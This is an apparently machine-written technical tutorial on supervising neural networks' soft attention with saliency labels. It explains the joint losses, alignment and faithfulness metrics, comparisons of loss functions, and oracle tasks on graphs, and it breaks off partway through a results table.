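# Supervising a model's soft attention with oracle saliency labels: what explanation supervision can and cannot teach a network

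## Soft attention, saliency labels and how the two are joined in training

Explanation supervision is a family of methods that train a neural network on two kinds of label at once. One label gives the right answer for an input, as in ordinary supervised learning. The other marks the parts of the input that justify the answer, such as the words that show a film review is negative. A network trained on answers alone may rely on a spurious correlation, where a feature predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Researchers add the marks hoping to steer the network towards evidence that still holds on new data. Judging whether this works requires checking whether the network's attention moves to the marked parts, whether its accuracy improves, and whether its answers come to depend on those parts.

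### Soft attention

A network with soft attention first turns its input into a list of vectors, one per unit. A unit may be a word or word piece (a token), an image patch, a node in a graph, a sentence or a passage. Call the vectors h₁, …, hₙ. A scoring function, which the network learns along with everything else, gives each unit a score sᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

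αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weights are positive and sum to one. The network uses them to compute a weighted average of the vectors, c = α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ, and passes c to the classifier.

If the three words "a dull film" have scores 0, 2 and 1, the exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. For simplicity, each word's vector here is a single number for sentiment: 0 for "a", −3 for "dull" and 0.5 for "film". The weighted average is about −1.9, whereas equal weights would give −0.8. If the score of "dull" rises to 3, its weight rises to 0.84 and the other two shrink, because the weights must sum to one.

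*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced soft attention for translation. The network computes a new weighted sum of the source sentence for every word it produces. Every step is differentiable, so the gradient of the training loss flows back through the weights, and the scoring function learns without anyone specifying where to attend. Attention supervision uses a loss that compares the weights with labels, and the gradient of this loss also flows back through the weights to the scores.

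Hard attention selects some units and discards the rest, so the discarded units cannot affect the answer. In soft attention, a unit with a small weight still contributes to the average. The encoder, the part of the network that produces the vectors, may also have mixed information about one word into its neighbour's vector before the attention step.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, compute many sets of attention weights for each text. In the original design, from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each unit. The score of unit j for unit i is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key. In matrix form, the output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads,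 in parallel, and the network stacks many layers. The base version of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and that much of this research uses, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it computes 144 tables of 100 by 100 weights for a text of 100 tokens.

Researchers therefore have to choose which weights to supervise. BERT adds a classification token to every text, and the classifier takes this token's final vector as input. Each head gives the token one set of weights over the text. Earlier studies usually supervise these weights, according to Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *BERT, are you paying attention?* Researchers agree less about which layers and heads to supervise. Some supervise all of them, some a few heads in every layer, and some only the final layer.

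### Where saliency labels come from

A saliency label marks which units matter for the answer, either with a yes or no for each unit or with a share for each. The most dependable kind is an oracle label, which is available when researchers build a task in which they can compute the relevant units. Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019) built such tasks with graphs in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*. In one task the network counts the green nodes, so each of the N green nodes gets a share of 1/N and every other node gets 0. In another it counts triangles, and a node's share is the number of triangles that include it, divided by the sum of those numbers over all nodes. If a graph consists of two triangles with a common edge, the two nodes on that edge get 1/3 each and the two outer nodes get 1/6 each.

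Their third task uses images of handwritten digits, cut into at most 75 patches. The saliency label gives an equal share to every patch that is not blank. This label is more of a sensible assumption than an oracle, since blank space helps to tell a 3 from an 8.

For ordinary text, the labels come from people. A rationale is the set of words that an annotator highlighted as the reason for an answer, and *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven datasets that include rationales. Annotators only partly agree on which words to highlight. Average Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, ranges from 0.62 to 0.85 across six of the datasets. Rationales are also often incomplete. An annotator may mark enough text to justify the answer and leave other evidence unmarked, so the absence of a mark is less informative than a mark.

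For images, a segmentation mask outlining the object can serve as the label, with each patch getting a share of the total according to how much of the object it contains. A second model can also supply labels. Knyazev and colleagues trained a network without attention, removed each node from the input graph in turn, measured how much the prediction changed, and rescaled those changes to sum to one. These labels don't require an annotator, but they carry over the first network's errors.

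Yes/no labels must be normalized before they can serve as a target for attention weights, which sum to one. If an annotator marks only "hate" in the sentence "I hate this movie", dividing each label by the number of marked words gives "hate" a weight of 1 and the other words 0. Some teams instead apply softmax to the zeros and ones, which gives "hate" 0.48 and each other word 0.17. The difference is larger for longer texts. In a 100-word text with five marked words, division gives each marked word 0.2, while softmax gives each marked word 0.025 and each unmarked word 0.009. The softmax target is then close to uniform, with seven eighths of the total weight on unmarked words.

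### The joint objective

Training then minimises a sum of two losses:

L = L_task + λ · L_attention

The task loss penalises wrong answers. The attention loss grows with the distance between the attention weights and the saliency labels. The coefficient λ, which is zero or greater, sets how strongly the attention loss influences training. At λ = 0, the network trains on the task loss alone.

If the label in the "dull film" example is 0, 1, 0, its mean absolute difference from the weights 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 is 0.22. With a task loss of 0.40 and λ = 1, the total loss is 0.62. Training can lower it by improving the answer, shifting weight to "dull", or both. Mean absolute error is one possible distance, and the best choice depends on the kind of label.

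λ needs to be chosen with care. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that if the two losses differ greatly in magnitude, the optimiser may in effect work on only one of them. Text length alone can cause such a difference. The mean absolute difference between two sets of n weights is at most 2/n, or 0.002 for a text of 1,000 tokens, so λ = 1 would leave the labels almost no influence. Some teams tune λ, while others leave it at 1.

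Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) point out in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* that this scheme needs rationales only during training. At test time the network receives only the input, so any benefit must already be in its parameters.

### What the second loss can act on

The second loss needs the least extra computation when it acts on the attention weights, because the network already computes them. It can instead act on an attribution method, a procedure that scores how much each unit contributed to the output. Gradient-based attribution methods take the derivative of the output with respect to a unit's vector, which measures how the output would respond to a small change in that unit. They also work on networks without attention.

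*Saliency Learning* (Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues, 2019), an early example for text, used convolutional networks. For each word i, the researchers summed the derivatives over all dimensions of its vector to get one number gᵢ. They added the loss λ Σᵢ max(0, −Zᵢgᵢ), where Zᵢ is 1 for a marked word and 0 otherwise. This penalises marked words whose gᵢ is negative and adds nothing for unmarked words. They chose this form because annotators can easily point to words that support a class but can rarely declare a word wholly irrelevant. To avoid new annotation, they reused existing labels, marking the words that name an event in an event-detection task and the correct answer in a fill-in-the-blank task.

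On ACE 2005, a benchmark for finding events in text, the share of marked words with a positive gradient rose from 61.6% to 99.3%, and accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.9%. On three other datasets, accuracy rose by between 0.4 and 1.0 points. The 99.3% mostly shows that training met its own target, since the loss directly rewards positive gradients on marked words. Deleting the marked words is a better test of whether the network relies on them. This reduced the proportion of events the network found by 41%, compared with 33% for a network with ordinary training. Reliance on the marked words therefore increased, but by much less than the 99.3% figure would suggest.

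A third option is a saliency predictor, a separate output or module that learns to predict which units matter. Its place in the network determines whether it limits what the classifier can use. In one of the designs that DeYoung and colleagues tested, a first model learns from human highlights to extract a rationale, and a second model receives only the extracted text. In other designs, the predictor sits beside the classifier and shares its encoder. The classifier still receives the whole input, so the predictor can identify the right sentence while the classifier bases its answer on other text.

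### Alignment and faithfulness

Alignment is how well a model's attention or attribution scores match the saliency labels. Faithfulness is how well those scores reflect what the model's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, similarly distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human labels cannot measure faithfulness, because these labels record what a model should do, and an explanation has to be just as accurate when the model is wrong. They also advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some inputs.

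The usual measure of alignment is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen labelled unit has a higher score than a randomly chosen unlabelled one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some authors multiply it by 100. AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores. Weights of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33 on "a dull film" give an AUC of 1 if "dull" is the labelled word, even though its weight is barely higher than the others.

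When a model selects a definite stretch of text or region of an image, intersection-over-union is more suitable. It divides the number of units in both the selection and the label by the number in at least one of them. If the model selects words 4 to 9 and the label highlights words 3 to 8, the score is 5/7, or about 0.71.

Tests of faithfulness change the input and watch the output. DeYoung and colleagues use two, both of which start from the probability that the model gave to its original prediction:

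- Comprehensiveness is the fall in that probability after deletion of the highlighted units. A large fall means that the model was using them.
- Sufficiency is the fall when the model sees only the highlighted units. Here a small fall is good.

If a model is 90% confident on the full text, 30% confident without the highlighted words and 85% confident with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. For scores without a clear cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in order of importance and average the results. Deletion tests need a comparison with random deletion, because removing any half of a text does some damage. Another weakness, described by Sun (2026) in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, is that a text with missing tokens may be unlike anything in the training data, so part of the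 fall in confidence may come from the unfamiliar input.

DeYoung and colleagues' results on film reviews show that the two properties do not always occur together. They used several methods to score the words of each review for a single trained model, including the model's attention weights and LIME, which perturbs the input and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.

| Source of the word scores | Agreement with human highlights | Comprehensiveness |
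|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 |

The agreement column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. Attention matched the human highlights best, but deleting the words LIME ranked highest changed the prediction more than deleting those attention ranked highest. On two of the seven datasets, however, LIME did better on both measures.

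Supervision rewards the network for producing scores that match the labels, so Ferreira and colleagues separate the guided attribution, which training pushes towards the labels, from non-guided attributions, which the researcher computes afterwards with other methods as a check. In some networks, they found that the guided scores moved a long way towards the labels while the non-guided ones hardly moved.

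### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Doubts about attention predate much of this work. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, and compared the networks' attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. The rankings agreed only weakly. On a large set of film reviews, the correlation with gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. For each input, they then searched for very different attention weights that left the output almost unchanged, and they often found them. For one negative review, the prediction was the same whether the weights singled out "waste", as they originally did, or "was".

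Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a trained component computes a network's attention weights, so they cannot be set freely for each input. Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained network would produce their alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to copy the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked, but the new weights were usually less informative. When they used the new weights to guide a simpler classifier that processes each word separately, its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on film reviews was 0.700, compared with 0.905 with the original weights. They concluded that attention can provide a plausible explanation, and that whether it is also faithful depends on the task and the model.

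Jain and Wallace themselves suggested that tying attention to human rationales was potentially promising. A check by Wiegreffe and Pinter suggests that it may achieve little on some tasks. They fixed the attention weights at equal values and retrained the network, and F1 on a news classification task fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a network can do almost as well without learned attention weights, training it on saliency labels can change its attention map while leaving its predictions much the same.

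## Cross-entropy, KL divergence and other losses: which fits which label

In the "dull film" example, we measured the distance between attention weights and saliency labels by mean absolute error. Squared error, cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence are also common, and researchers have devised other losses for labels that mark several units. These losses differ in how strongly they act on each score and in whether they require the network to divide its attention evenly among the relevant units. The choice depends mostly on the label, which may single out one unit, give every unit a share, mark several units as relevant, or mark none.

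### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Let q be the target, a list of non-negative shares that sum to one, and let α be the attention weights. Cross-entropy is

CE(q, α) = −Σᵢ qᵢ log αᵢ

where log is the natural logarithm. KL divergence is

KL(q‖α) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/αᵢ) = Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ − Σᵢ qᵢ log αᵢ

The last term, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy. The term before it is −H(q), where H(q) = −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ is the entropy of the target, a measure of how spread out it is. Therefore

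CE(q, α) = H(q) + KL(q‖α)

If the target q is fixed, its entropy H(q) is constant during training. When the attention weights match the target, KL divergence is zero, but cross-entropy is still H(q), which is log k for a target spread evenly over k units (0.69 for two units and 1.61 for five). So a cross-entropy curve that levels off above zero is not in itself a sign of failure.

The gradient shows how training moves the scores. Since log αᵢ = sᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), the derivative of log αᵢ with respect to sⱼ is 1 − αⱼ when i = j and −αⱼ otherwise. Multiplying by −qᵢ and summing over i gives

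∂CE/∂sⱼ = αⱼ Σᵢ qᵢ − qⱼ = αⱼ − qⱼ

The last step holds because the shares sum to one. KL divergence has the same gradient because it differs from cross-entropy only by a constant. With weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 on "a dull film" and a target of 0, 1, 0, the gradient is 0.09, −0.33 and 0.24. Training moves each score against its gradient, so the score for "dull" rises and the other two fall.

Unlike cross-entropy, squared error, ½ Σᵢ (αᵢ − qᵢ)², has a small gradient for any unit that currently receives little attention, even if the unit is relevant. This is because its gradient on sⱼ is αⱼ(dⱼ − Σᵢ αᵢdᵢ), where dᵢ = αᵢ − qᵢ, and the factor αⱼ is small for such units. Suppose three units have weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the second is the correct one. Cross-entropy gives its score a gradient of −0.99, and squared error gives −0.02. When attention is uniform over n units, the squared-error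 gradient is exactly 1/n of the cross-entropy gradient, so in a text of 100 tokens the same λ gives the labels a hundredth of the influence.

### When the choice between them matters

KL divergence is not symmetric. The reversed form, KL(α‖q) = Σᵢ αᵢ log(αᵢ/qᵢ), divides by the target shares, so it is infinite if a unit with a target share of zero has any attention weight. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so reversed KL needs a positive target share for every unit. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, could use it because their automatic word-importance scores are positive for every token. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation*, start from masks of the signer's hands and face on an 8 by 8 grid and pass each mask through a softmax, which makes all 64 shares positive.

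The two directions also penalise different mistakes. Suppose five units have target shares of 0.02, 0.47, 0.02, 0.47 and 0.02. One network spreads its attention evenly, with 0.2 on each unit. Another has weights of 0.02, 0.90, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.02, so it puts most of its attention on the second unit and very little on the fourth. Forward KL is lower for the even network (0.67 against 0.85), while reversed KL is lower for the concentrated one (0.49 against 1.04). Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, call the forward direction mode-covering, since it most heavily penalises missing part of the target, and the reversed direction mode-seeking, since it most heavily penalises weight where the target has little.

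Cross-entropy and forward KL also differ when the target changes during training, for instance because another part of the network produces it. The target's entropy H(q) is then no longer constant, and training can lower the cross-entropy by making the target sharper. If the weights and the target are both (0.5, 0.5), KL is already zero, but cross-entropy is 0.69 and would fall to zero if both moved to (1, 0), whether or not the input supports that change.

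The usual remedy is a stop-gradient, which makes the two gradients equal again by treating the target as a constant during each update. Harvey and colleagues use one in a classifier for CT scans. Their target is a bell curve fitted to the network's own attention over the slices of a scan, recomputed before every update. *OISD* (2026) trains the attention of one layer of a language model towards that of the final layer, which it holds fixed in the same way.

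A third difference arises when the target does not sum to one. For a raw yes/no mask y with k ones, the gradient is kαⱼ − yⱼ = k(αⱼ − yⱼ/k). This is k times the gradient for a target of 1/k on each marked unit, so a text with 20 marked words has 20 times the weight of a text with one. Annotators who highlight more words therefore have more influence on training.

In multi-label classification, where an item can belong to several classes, the raw version is called the pick-all-labels loss. *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss* (2023) describes it as the default in PyTorch. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) defines a normalised version that divides each label by the number of positives.

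### One relevant unit, or a share for every unit

The simplest label marks one correct unit r. The target's entropy is then zero, so cross-entropy and KL divergence both equal −log αᵣ. The loss is 4.6 when the correct unit has 1% of the attention, 0.69 at 50% and 0.11 at 90%. Most of the alternatives below reduce to the same formula, so the choice of loss matters little for such labels, except that squared error gives a weak gradient on units with little attention.

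Forward KL or cross-entropy suits graded shares because the network should reproduce each unit's share. KL divergence is easier to monitor because it is zero for a perfect match on any graph, whereas the minimum cross-entropy depends on the label. In the triangle-counting task, that minimum is 1.33 for the graph with two triangles, whose shares are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and 1.10 for a graph with one triangle. Averaging cross-entropy over many graphs therefore mixes the network's errors with these minimums. Knyazev and colleagues used KL divergence for their graph nodes.

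### Several relevant units

Human highlights and many other labels mark k units without indicating how to divide attention among them. Giving each marked unit a share of 1/k turns the mask into a target distribution, but it also requires equal attention to those units, which the annotator never asked for. In the five-unit example, units 2 and 4 are relevant, so the target becomes 0.5 for each of them and 0 for the rest. The table compares uniform attention, the concentrated network and a network that divides its attention evenly between the relevant units, with 0.02 on each of the others.

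| Loss | Uniform, 0.2 each | 0.90 and 0.04 on units 2 and 4 | 0.47 and 0.47 on units 2 and 4 | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.61 | 1.66 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Squared error, halved | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Cosine loss | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Mass loss | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Binary cross-entropy on softmax weights | 3.89 | 3.38 | 1.57 | 1.39 |

The concentrated network has 94% of its attention on relevant units, compared with 40% for uniform attention. Cross-entropy and squared error nevertheless score it as worse. To see why, let m be the total weight on the relevant units, and let rᵢ = αᵢ/m describe how the network divides that weight among them. With u for the even division of 1/k each, cross-entropy splits into

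CE = −log m + log k + KL(u‖r)

The first term measures how much attention misses the relevant units, the second is a constant, and the third measures unevenness. The terms are 0.06, 0.69 and 0.91 for the concentrated network, and 0.92, 0.69 and 0 for uniform attention. Compared with uniform attention, the concentrated network's penalty for unevenness slightly outweighs its gain from attending to relevant units. Its gradient on the second unit's score is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, so training would lower the score of a relevant unit that the network already attends to.

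The mass loss keeps only the first term:

L_mass = −log Σ_{relevant} αᵢ

The negative log of the total attention on relevant units drops from 0.92 for the uniform network to 0.06 for the concentrated one, and it does not depend on how that attention is divided between units 2 and 4. Its gradient is αⱼ for an irrelevant unit and αⱼ − rⱼ for a relevant one, where the target rⱼ is the unit's current share of the attention on relevant units. Training therefore raises all relevant scores, but in proportion to their current weights. In the example, the gradient is −0.057 for unit 2 and −0.003 for unit 4, so a relevant unit that starts with little attention tends to keep getting little.

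Whether that is acceptable depends on the task. If a film review contains five damning phrases and any one of them would justify the answer, attention to one or two is enough, so the mass loss fits the label better. If the network has to count green nodes, attention to a single green node satisfies the mass loss but ignores the others. In that case equal shares are part of the oracle label, so the even target is correct.

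Herrewijnen and colleagues tested a linear version of the mass loss, (1 − m)/n, which is the total weight on unmarked tokens divided by the number of tokens, n. Its gradient is m/n times that of the logarithmic form. With 5% of the attention on the marked words of a 100-token text, the gradient is 2,000 times smaller, so the two forms need very different values of λ. They also describe an order loss that Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2022, which requires only that every marked token have a higher weight than every unmarked one.

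Another option is to score each unit separately. The sigmoid function turns a score into a number pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−sᵢ)) between 0 and 1, and binary cross-entropy compares it with the yes/no label:

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

The gradient on each score is pᵢ − yᵢ. *sigmoidF1* (2021), a paper on multi-label classification, calls this approach one-versus-all. The outputs no longer have to sum to 1, so any number of them can approach 1 together and the loss can approach zero for every k. The network can still use the softmax of the same scores as weights when it averages its vectors.

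The drawback is that unmarked units usually outnumber marked ones. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, five of them marked, and every pᵢ is 0.5. Lowering every pᵢ to 0.01 cuts the average loss from 0.69 to 0.24. But this lowers all the scores by the same amount, so the softmax weights don't change.

Binary cross-entropy is less suitable for the softmax weights themselves, because the loss cannot reach zero when more than one unit is marked. Each marked unit contributes −log αᵢ, which is zero only if αᵢ = 1, but the weights must sum to one. The loss is smallest when all the attention is split equally among the k marked units, with 1/k on each. This minimum is k log k, or 1.39 for two units and 8.05 for five.

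Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, used this combination on the last-layer attention of four language models. The floor alone does no harm, since a constant has no gradient, but the terms for marked units have the same k-fold gradient as a raw mask in ordinary cross-entropy. Annotators marked between 1% and 46% of tokens on average, depending on the dataset, so the strength of the labels' effect varies widely between datasets.

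### Dividing a mask or taking its softmax

The even target assumes that the researcher divides the mask by k. Taking its softmax instead, as some teams do, gives the marked units a combined share of

ke/(ke + n − k)

For the earlier example of five marked tokens in 100, this is only 12.5%. The result depends only on the proportion of marked tokens. It is 70% when annotators mark 46% of a text and under 3% when they mark 1%.

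Such a target can undo good attention. If a network already puts 94% of its attention on the five marked tokens, each has a weight of 0.188. The target for each is 0.025, so the gradient on each of their scores is 0.163, and training will lower those scores until 87.5% of the attention is on unmarked tokens. AUC does not reveal the problem because the marked tokens still rank first, which keeps it at 1.

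Herrewijnen and colleagues took the softmax of their masks, and they report that three earlier studies did the same while three others normalised theirs. This difference in preparation can matter more than the choice between KL divergence and squared error, since both losses train the network to match whatever target it is given. Hu and colleagues divide the mask values by a temperature T before taking the softmax. At T = 0.1, the five marked tokens in the example would together get 99.9% of the target, and every other token would still get a positive share.

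### No relevant units

Some inputs contain nothing to mark. A scan may show no injury, and a word in a translation may correspond to no word in the source. Softmax weights still sum to one, so the attention has to go somewhere, and the losses treat an empty mask in different ways:

- Dividing the mask by k is impossible when k = 0, and the mass loss is infinite.
- Cross-entropy with the raw mask is zero, so the input has no effect on attention.
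- The softmax of an all-zero mask is 1/n for every unit, so training pulls attention towards uniform, whether or not the researcher intended it.
- Separate sigmoids can all approach zero, which records that nothing is relevant, though lowering every score equally does not change the softmax weights.

Researchers have handled the problem in several ways. In *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention*, Liu, Utiyama and colleagues (2016) gave an unaligned word the label of its nearest aligned neighbour, preferring the one to the right. In *Attention Grounded Enhancement for Visual Document Retrieval*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied their second loss only to pages that answer the query, on the grounds that an irrelevant page has no correct attention pattern.

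According to Harvey and colleagues, the right attention for a scan without positive slices is an open problem. They found a flaw in one obvious answer, weighting all slices equally, when they estimated the best achievable accuracy. For that estimate, they averaged the labelled slices of positive scans and considered averaging all the slices of negative ones. The slices at either end of a scan are dark, so a classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by the darkness of the average. They instead gave each negative scan the slice pattern of a randomly chosen positive one.

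### Direct comparisons

Liu and colleagues made one of the earliest comparisons of losses, using Bahdanau and colleagues' design for Chinese-to-English translation. They took labels for 1.8 million sentence pairs from GIZA++, a standard word aligner. When GIZA++ linked a translated word to several source words, they gave each source word an equal share of the label. They tried squared error, cross-entropy and a "multiplication" loss, −log Σₜ Σᵢ αₜᵢqₜᵢ, which takes a single logarithm of the sum over all translation words t and source words i. *Guided Alignment Training for Topic-Aware Neural Machine Translation*, also from 2016, proposed supervising attention with either cross-entropy or squared error.

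Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries*, repeated the comparison for a system that turns questions about a table into database queries. They had matched the words of 11,276 questions with parts of the correct query by hand. Cross-entropy came first in translation and squared error came first in parsing:

| Loss | Translation, BLEU (Liu and colleagues) | Parsing, % of queries returning the right answer (Shi and colleagues) |
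|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 39.4 | 60.9 ± 0.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 40.0 | 60.3 ± 1.0 |
| Multiplication | 39.6 | 59.4 ± 1.0 |

All three scores on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, were higher than the 38.7 of the same network without attention supervision. Cross-entropy raised test scores by an average of 2.2 points and reduced the alignment error rate from 50.6% to 43.3%. Replacing GIZA++ with another aligner lowered the development score from 40.0 to 39.6, so the source of the labels mattered about as much as the loss.

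In the parsing results, squared error leads cross-entropy by 0.6 points, which is less than the reported spread, so the lead is weak evidence of a real reversal. Shi and colleagues also took a separate logarithm for each set of weights in the multiplication loss. With a target of 1/k on each of the k aligned units, this loss equals the mass loss plus log k, so the two have the same gradient. When only one unit is aligned, it also equals cross-entropy, so any real difference between the multiplication and cross-entropy results must come from alignments with several units.

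The differences between losses are also small compared with the potential gain from better attention. When Shi and colleagues replaced the attention weights with the annotated alignments in both training and testing, the proportion of exactly correct queries rose from 37.8% to 61.7%. Supervised attention reached only 40.3% to 41.8%, depending on the loss.

Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, had more trouble with softmax weights. They trained recurrent networks on hate speech, restaurant reviews and sentence pairs, with yes/no highlights as labels. Supervising the weights directly "did not work out in practice", they write, without giving figures or naming the loss. They instead passed the scores through a sigmoid and compared the results pᵢ with the labels by the Jaccard index, a soft version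 of intersection-over-union:

J = Σᵢ pᵢyᵢ / (Σᵢ pᵢ + Σᵢ yᵢ − Σᵢ pᵢyᵢ)

Training needs to minimise 1 − J, although the printed formula omits the subtraction. Only this loss uses the sigmoid, and the network still averages its vectors with softmax weights.

The Jaccard loss suits sparse highlights because it gives no credit for correctly ignoring a token. In the example of 100 tokens with five marked, lowering every pᵢ from 0.5 to 0.01 reduces binary cross-entropy by almost two thirds but raises the Jaccard loss from 0.95 to 0.99. With the Jaccard loss, attention matched the highlights better on all three datasets, though classification got worse on the sentence pairs.

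Nguyen and colleagues also used forward KL to train the softmax weights towards graded labels, which they built from simple rules about parts of speech. This improved agreement with the human highlights on two of the three datasets. The failure may therefore have come from combining softmax weights with a yes/no mask, as the arithmetic above suggests.

Cui and colleagues tested three losses for a system that retrieves screenshots of document pages to answer a query. Their labels are graded attention maps from a larger vision-language model, but the loss acts on the similarity between each image patch and the query, so this is not strictly attention supervision. The cosine loss, one minus the cosine of the angle between the attention map and the patch similarities, gave the best retrieval. A loss on the patches with the highest attention in the larger model, of the same form as the mass loss,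 was sensitive to how many patches it included. KL divergence did worst.

Cui and colleagues attribute the result to KL divergence requiring a match on every patch, including unimportant ones. The way they built the target could also explain it. The teacher's attention weights are already small fractions, and the KL version applies a softmax to them. If one patch has a weight of 0.05 and another 0.0005, the first is 100 times larger before the softmax but only 1.05 times larger afterwards. The KL loss therefore trained the retriever towards a nearly uniform map. The cosine loss used the weights without a softmax, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of KL divergence.

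KL did better than squared error in Harvey and colleagues' experiments on true soft attention. They used AUC to measure how well the attention weights picked out the slices with bleeding in head CT scans. Forward KL scored 0.871, reversed KL 0.869 and squared error 0.834, compared with 0.736 for the same network without guidance. The three losses hardly differed in classifying whole scans, with AUCs of 0.925, 0.919 and 0.924 in the same order. All three used λ = 1. When attention is nearly even over 40 slices, the squared error they used has about a twentieth of KL's gradient, so it may have scored lower only because its λ was too small.

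Two studies of images favour squared error. In *CanopyFormer* (2026), which maps forest in aerial images, replacing squared error with KL lowered the Dice score, a measure of overlap with the true forest area, by 11 points. The paper suggests this is because KL penalises the ratio of attention to target and so acts most on pixels with a low target. That describes reversed KL better than forward KL, whose gradient on softmax scores is the difference α − q. *ChartGaze* (2025) trained a vision-language model to match where people look on charts, and squared error with extra weight on heavily viewed regions reproduced human gaze better than KL. *OpenVAM* (2026), which predicts where people look in images, adds KL, squared error and three measures of similarity into one loss.

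### Why no ranking carries over

These experiments differed in more than the loss. Shi and colleagues supervised attention with one aligned unit or a few, Harvey and colleagues used smooth curves, and Cui and colleagues used a teacher's noisy maps on scores that were not attention weights. Changing only the label can reverse the ranking of two losses, as in the five-unit example, where the concentrated network scores worse than uniform attention under cross-entropy but far better under the mass loss.

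A second problem is that a shared λ gives different losses different strengths. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compared seven losses for keeping a language model's attention stable, and their values differed by four to five orders of magnitude. Squared-error losses were in the hundreds, while losses based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence stayed near 0.01. This divergence averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint. The paper adopted it because it never exceeds log 2 and remains finite when one distribution has zeros where the other does not.

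The setting of λ can matter more than the choice of loss. In Cui and colleagues' system, the cosine loss raised nDCG@1, a score for the top-ranked page, from 54.8 to 61.8 at λ = 0.1, but only to 56.7 at λ = 0.5. Shi and colleagues kept λ at 0.2 for every loss, so a 0.6-point gap between squared error and cross-entropy could easily reflect their different gradients. Herrewijnen and colleagues tuned λ more thoroughly and found no loss that outperformed all the others.

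## Tasks where the right attention is known exactly

If attention supervision fails on film reviews, the labels may be wrong, the network may be unable to learn them, or attention may make little difference to the answer. Researchers can tell these explanations apart on artificial tasks, because they can compute the right attention for every input and give it to the network directly. Two early studies did this with small networks, one on graphs and one on sequences. Later work has used exact labels with transformers, more often for the intermediate results of a computation than for the attention weights.

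### Counting colours, counting triangles and reading digits

Knyazev and colleagues studied whether attention over nodes helps a network handle graphs unlike those it trained on. Their tasks are COLORS (count the green nodes), TRIANGLES (count the triangles) and MNIST-75SP (recognise a handwritten digit from at most 75 patches). The labels divide attention equally among the green nodes in COLORS and among the non-blank patches in MNIST-75SP. In TRIANGLES, a node's share depends on how many triangles include it.

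The triangle labels come from the adjacency matrix A, whose entry for nodes i and j is 1 if an edge joins them and 0 otherwise. The i-th diagonal entry of A³ is the number of three-step walks that start and end at node i. Each triangle that includes i produces two of these walks, one in each direction. Node i's share of the attention is its diagonal entry divided by the sum of all the diagonal entries. The number of triangles is that sum divided by 6.

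In both counting tasks, the training graphs have 4 to 25 nodes. The large test graphs have up to 200 nodes for COLORS and up to 100 for TRIANGLES. A harder COLORS test also gives some nodes colours that contain no green and never appeared in training. The harder digit test adds random noise to the brightness of every patch.

The networks are graph neural networks, which update each node's vector using the vectors of nearby nodes. GIN adds up the vectors of direct neighbours, while ChebyGIN also uses nodes several steps away. The digit task uses ChebyNet, a simpler related network. Without attention, the network applies global pooling, which sums the final vectors of all nodes or takes their maximum. With attention, it multiplies each node's vector by a softmax weight and deletes every node whose weight is below a threshold, so the soft weights lead to a hard selection. The attention loss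 is the KL divergence between the true shares and the weights, divided by the number of nodes and multiplied by a tuned coefficient.

The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last column, the network received the true weights instead of computing its own.

| Test | Global pooling | Attention without labels | Supervised attention | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLORS, large graphs, unseen colours (GIN) | 26 | 11 | 89 | 100 |
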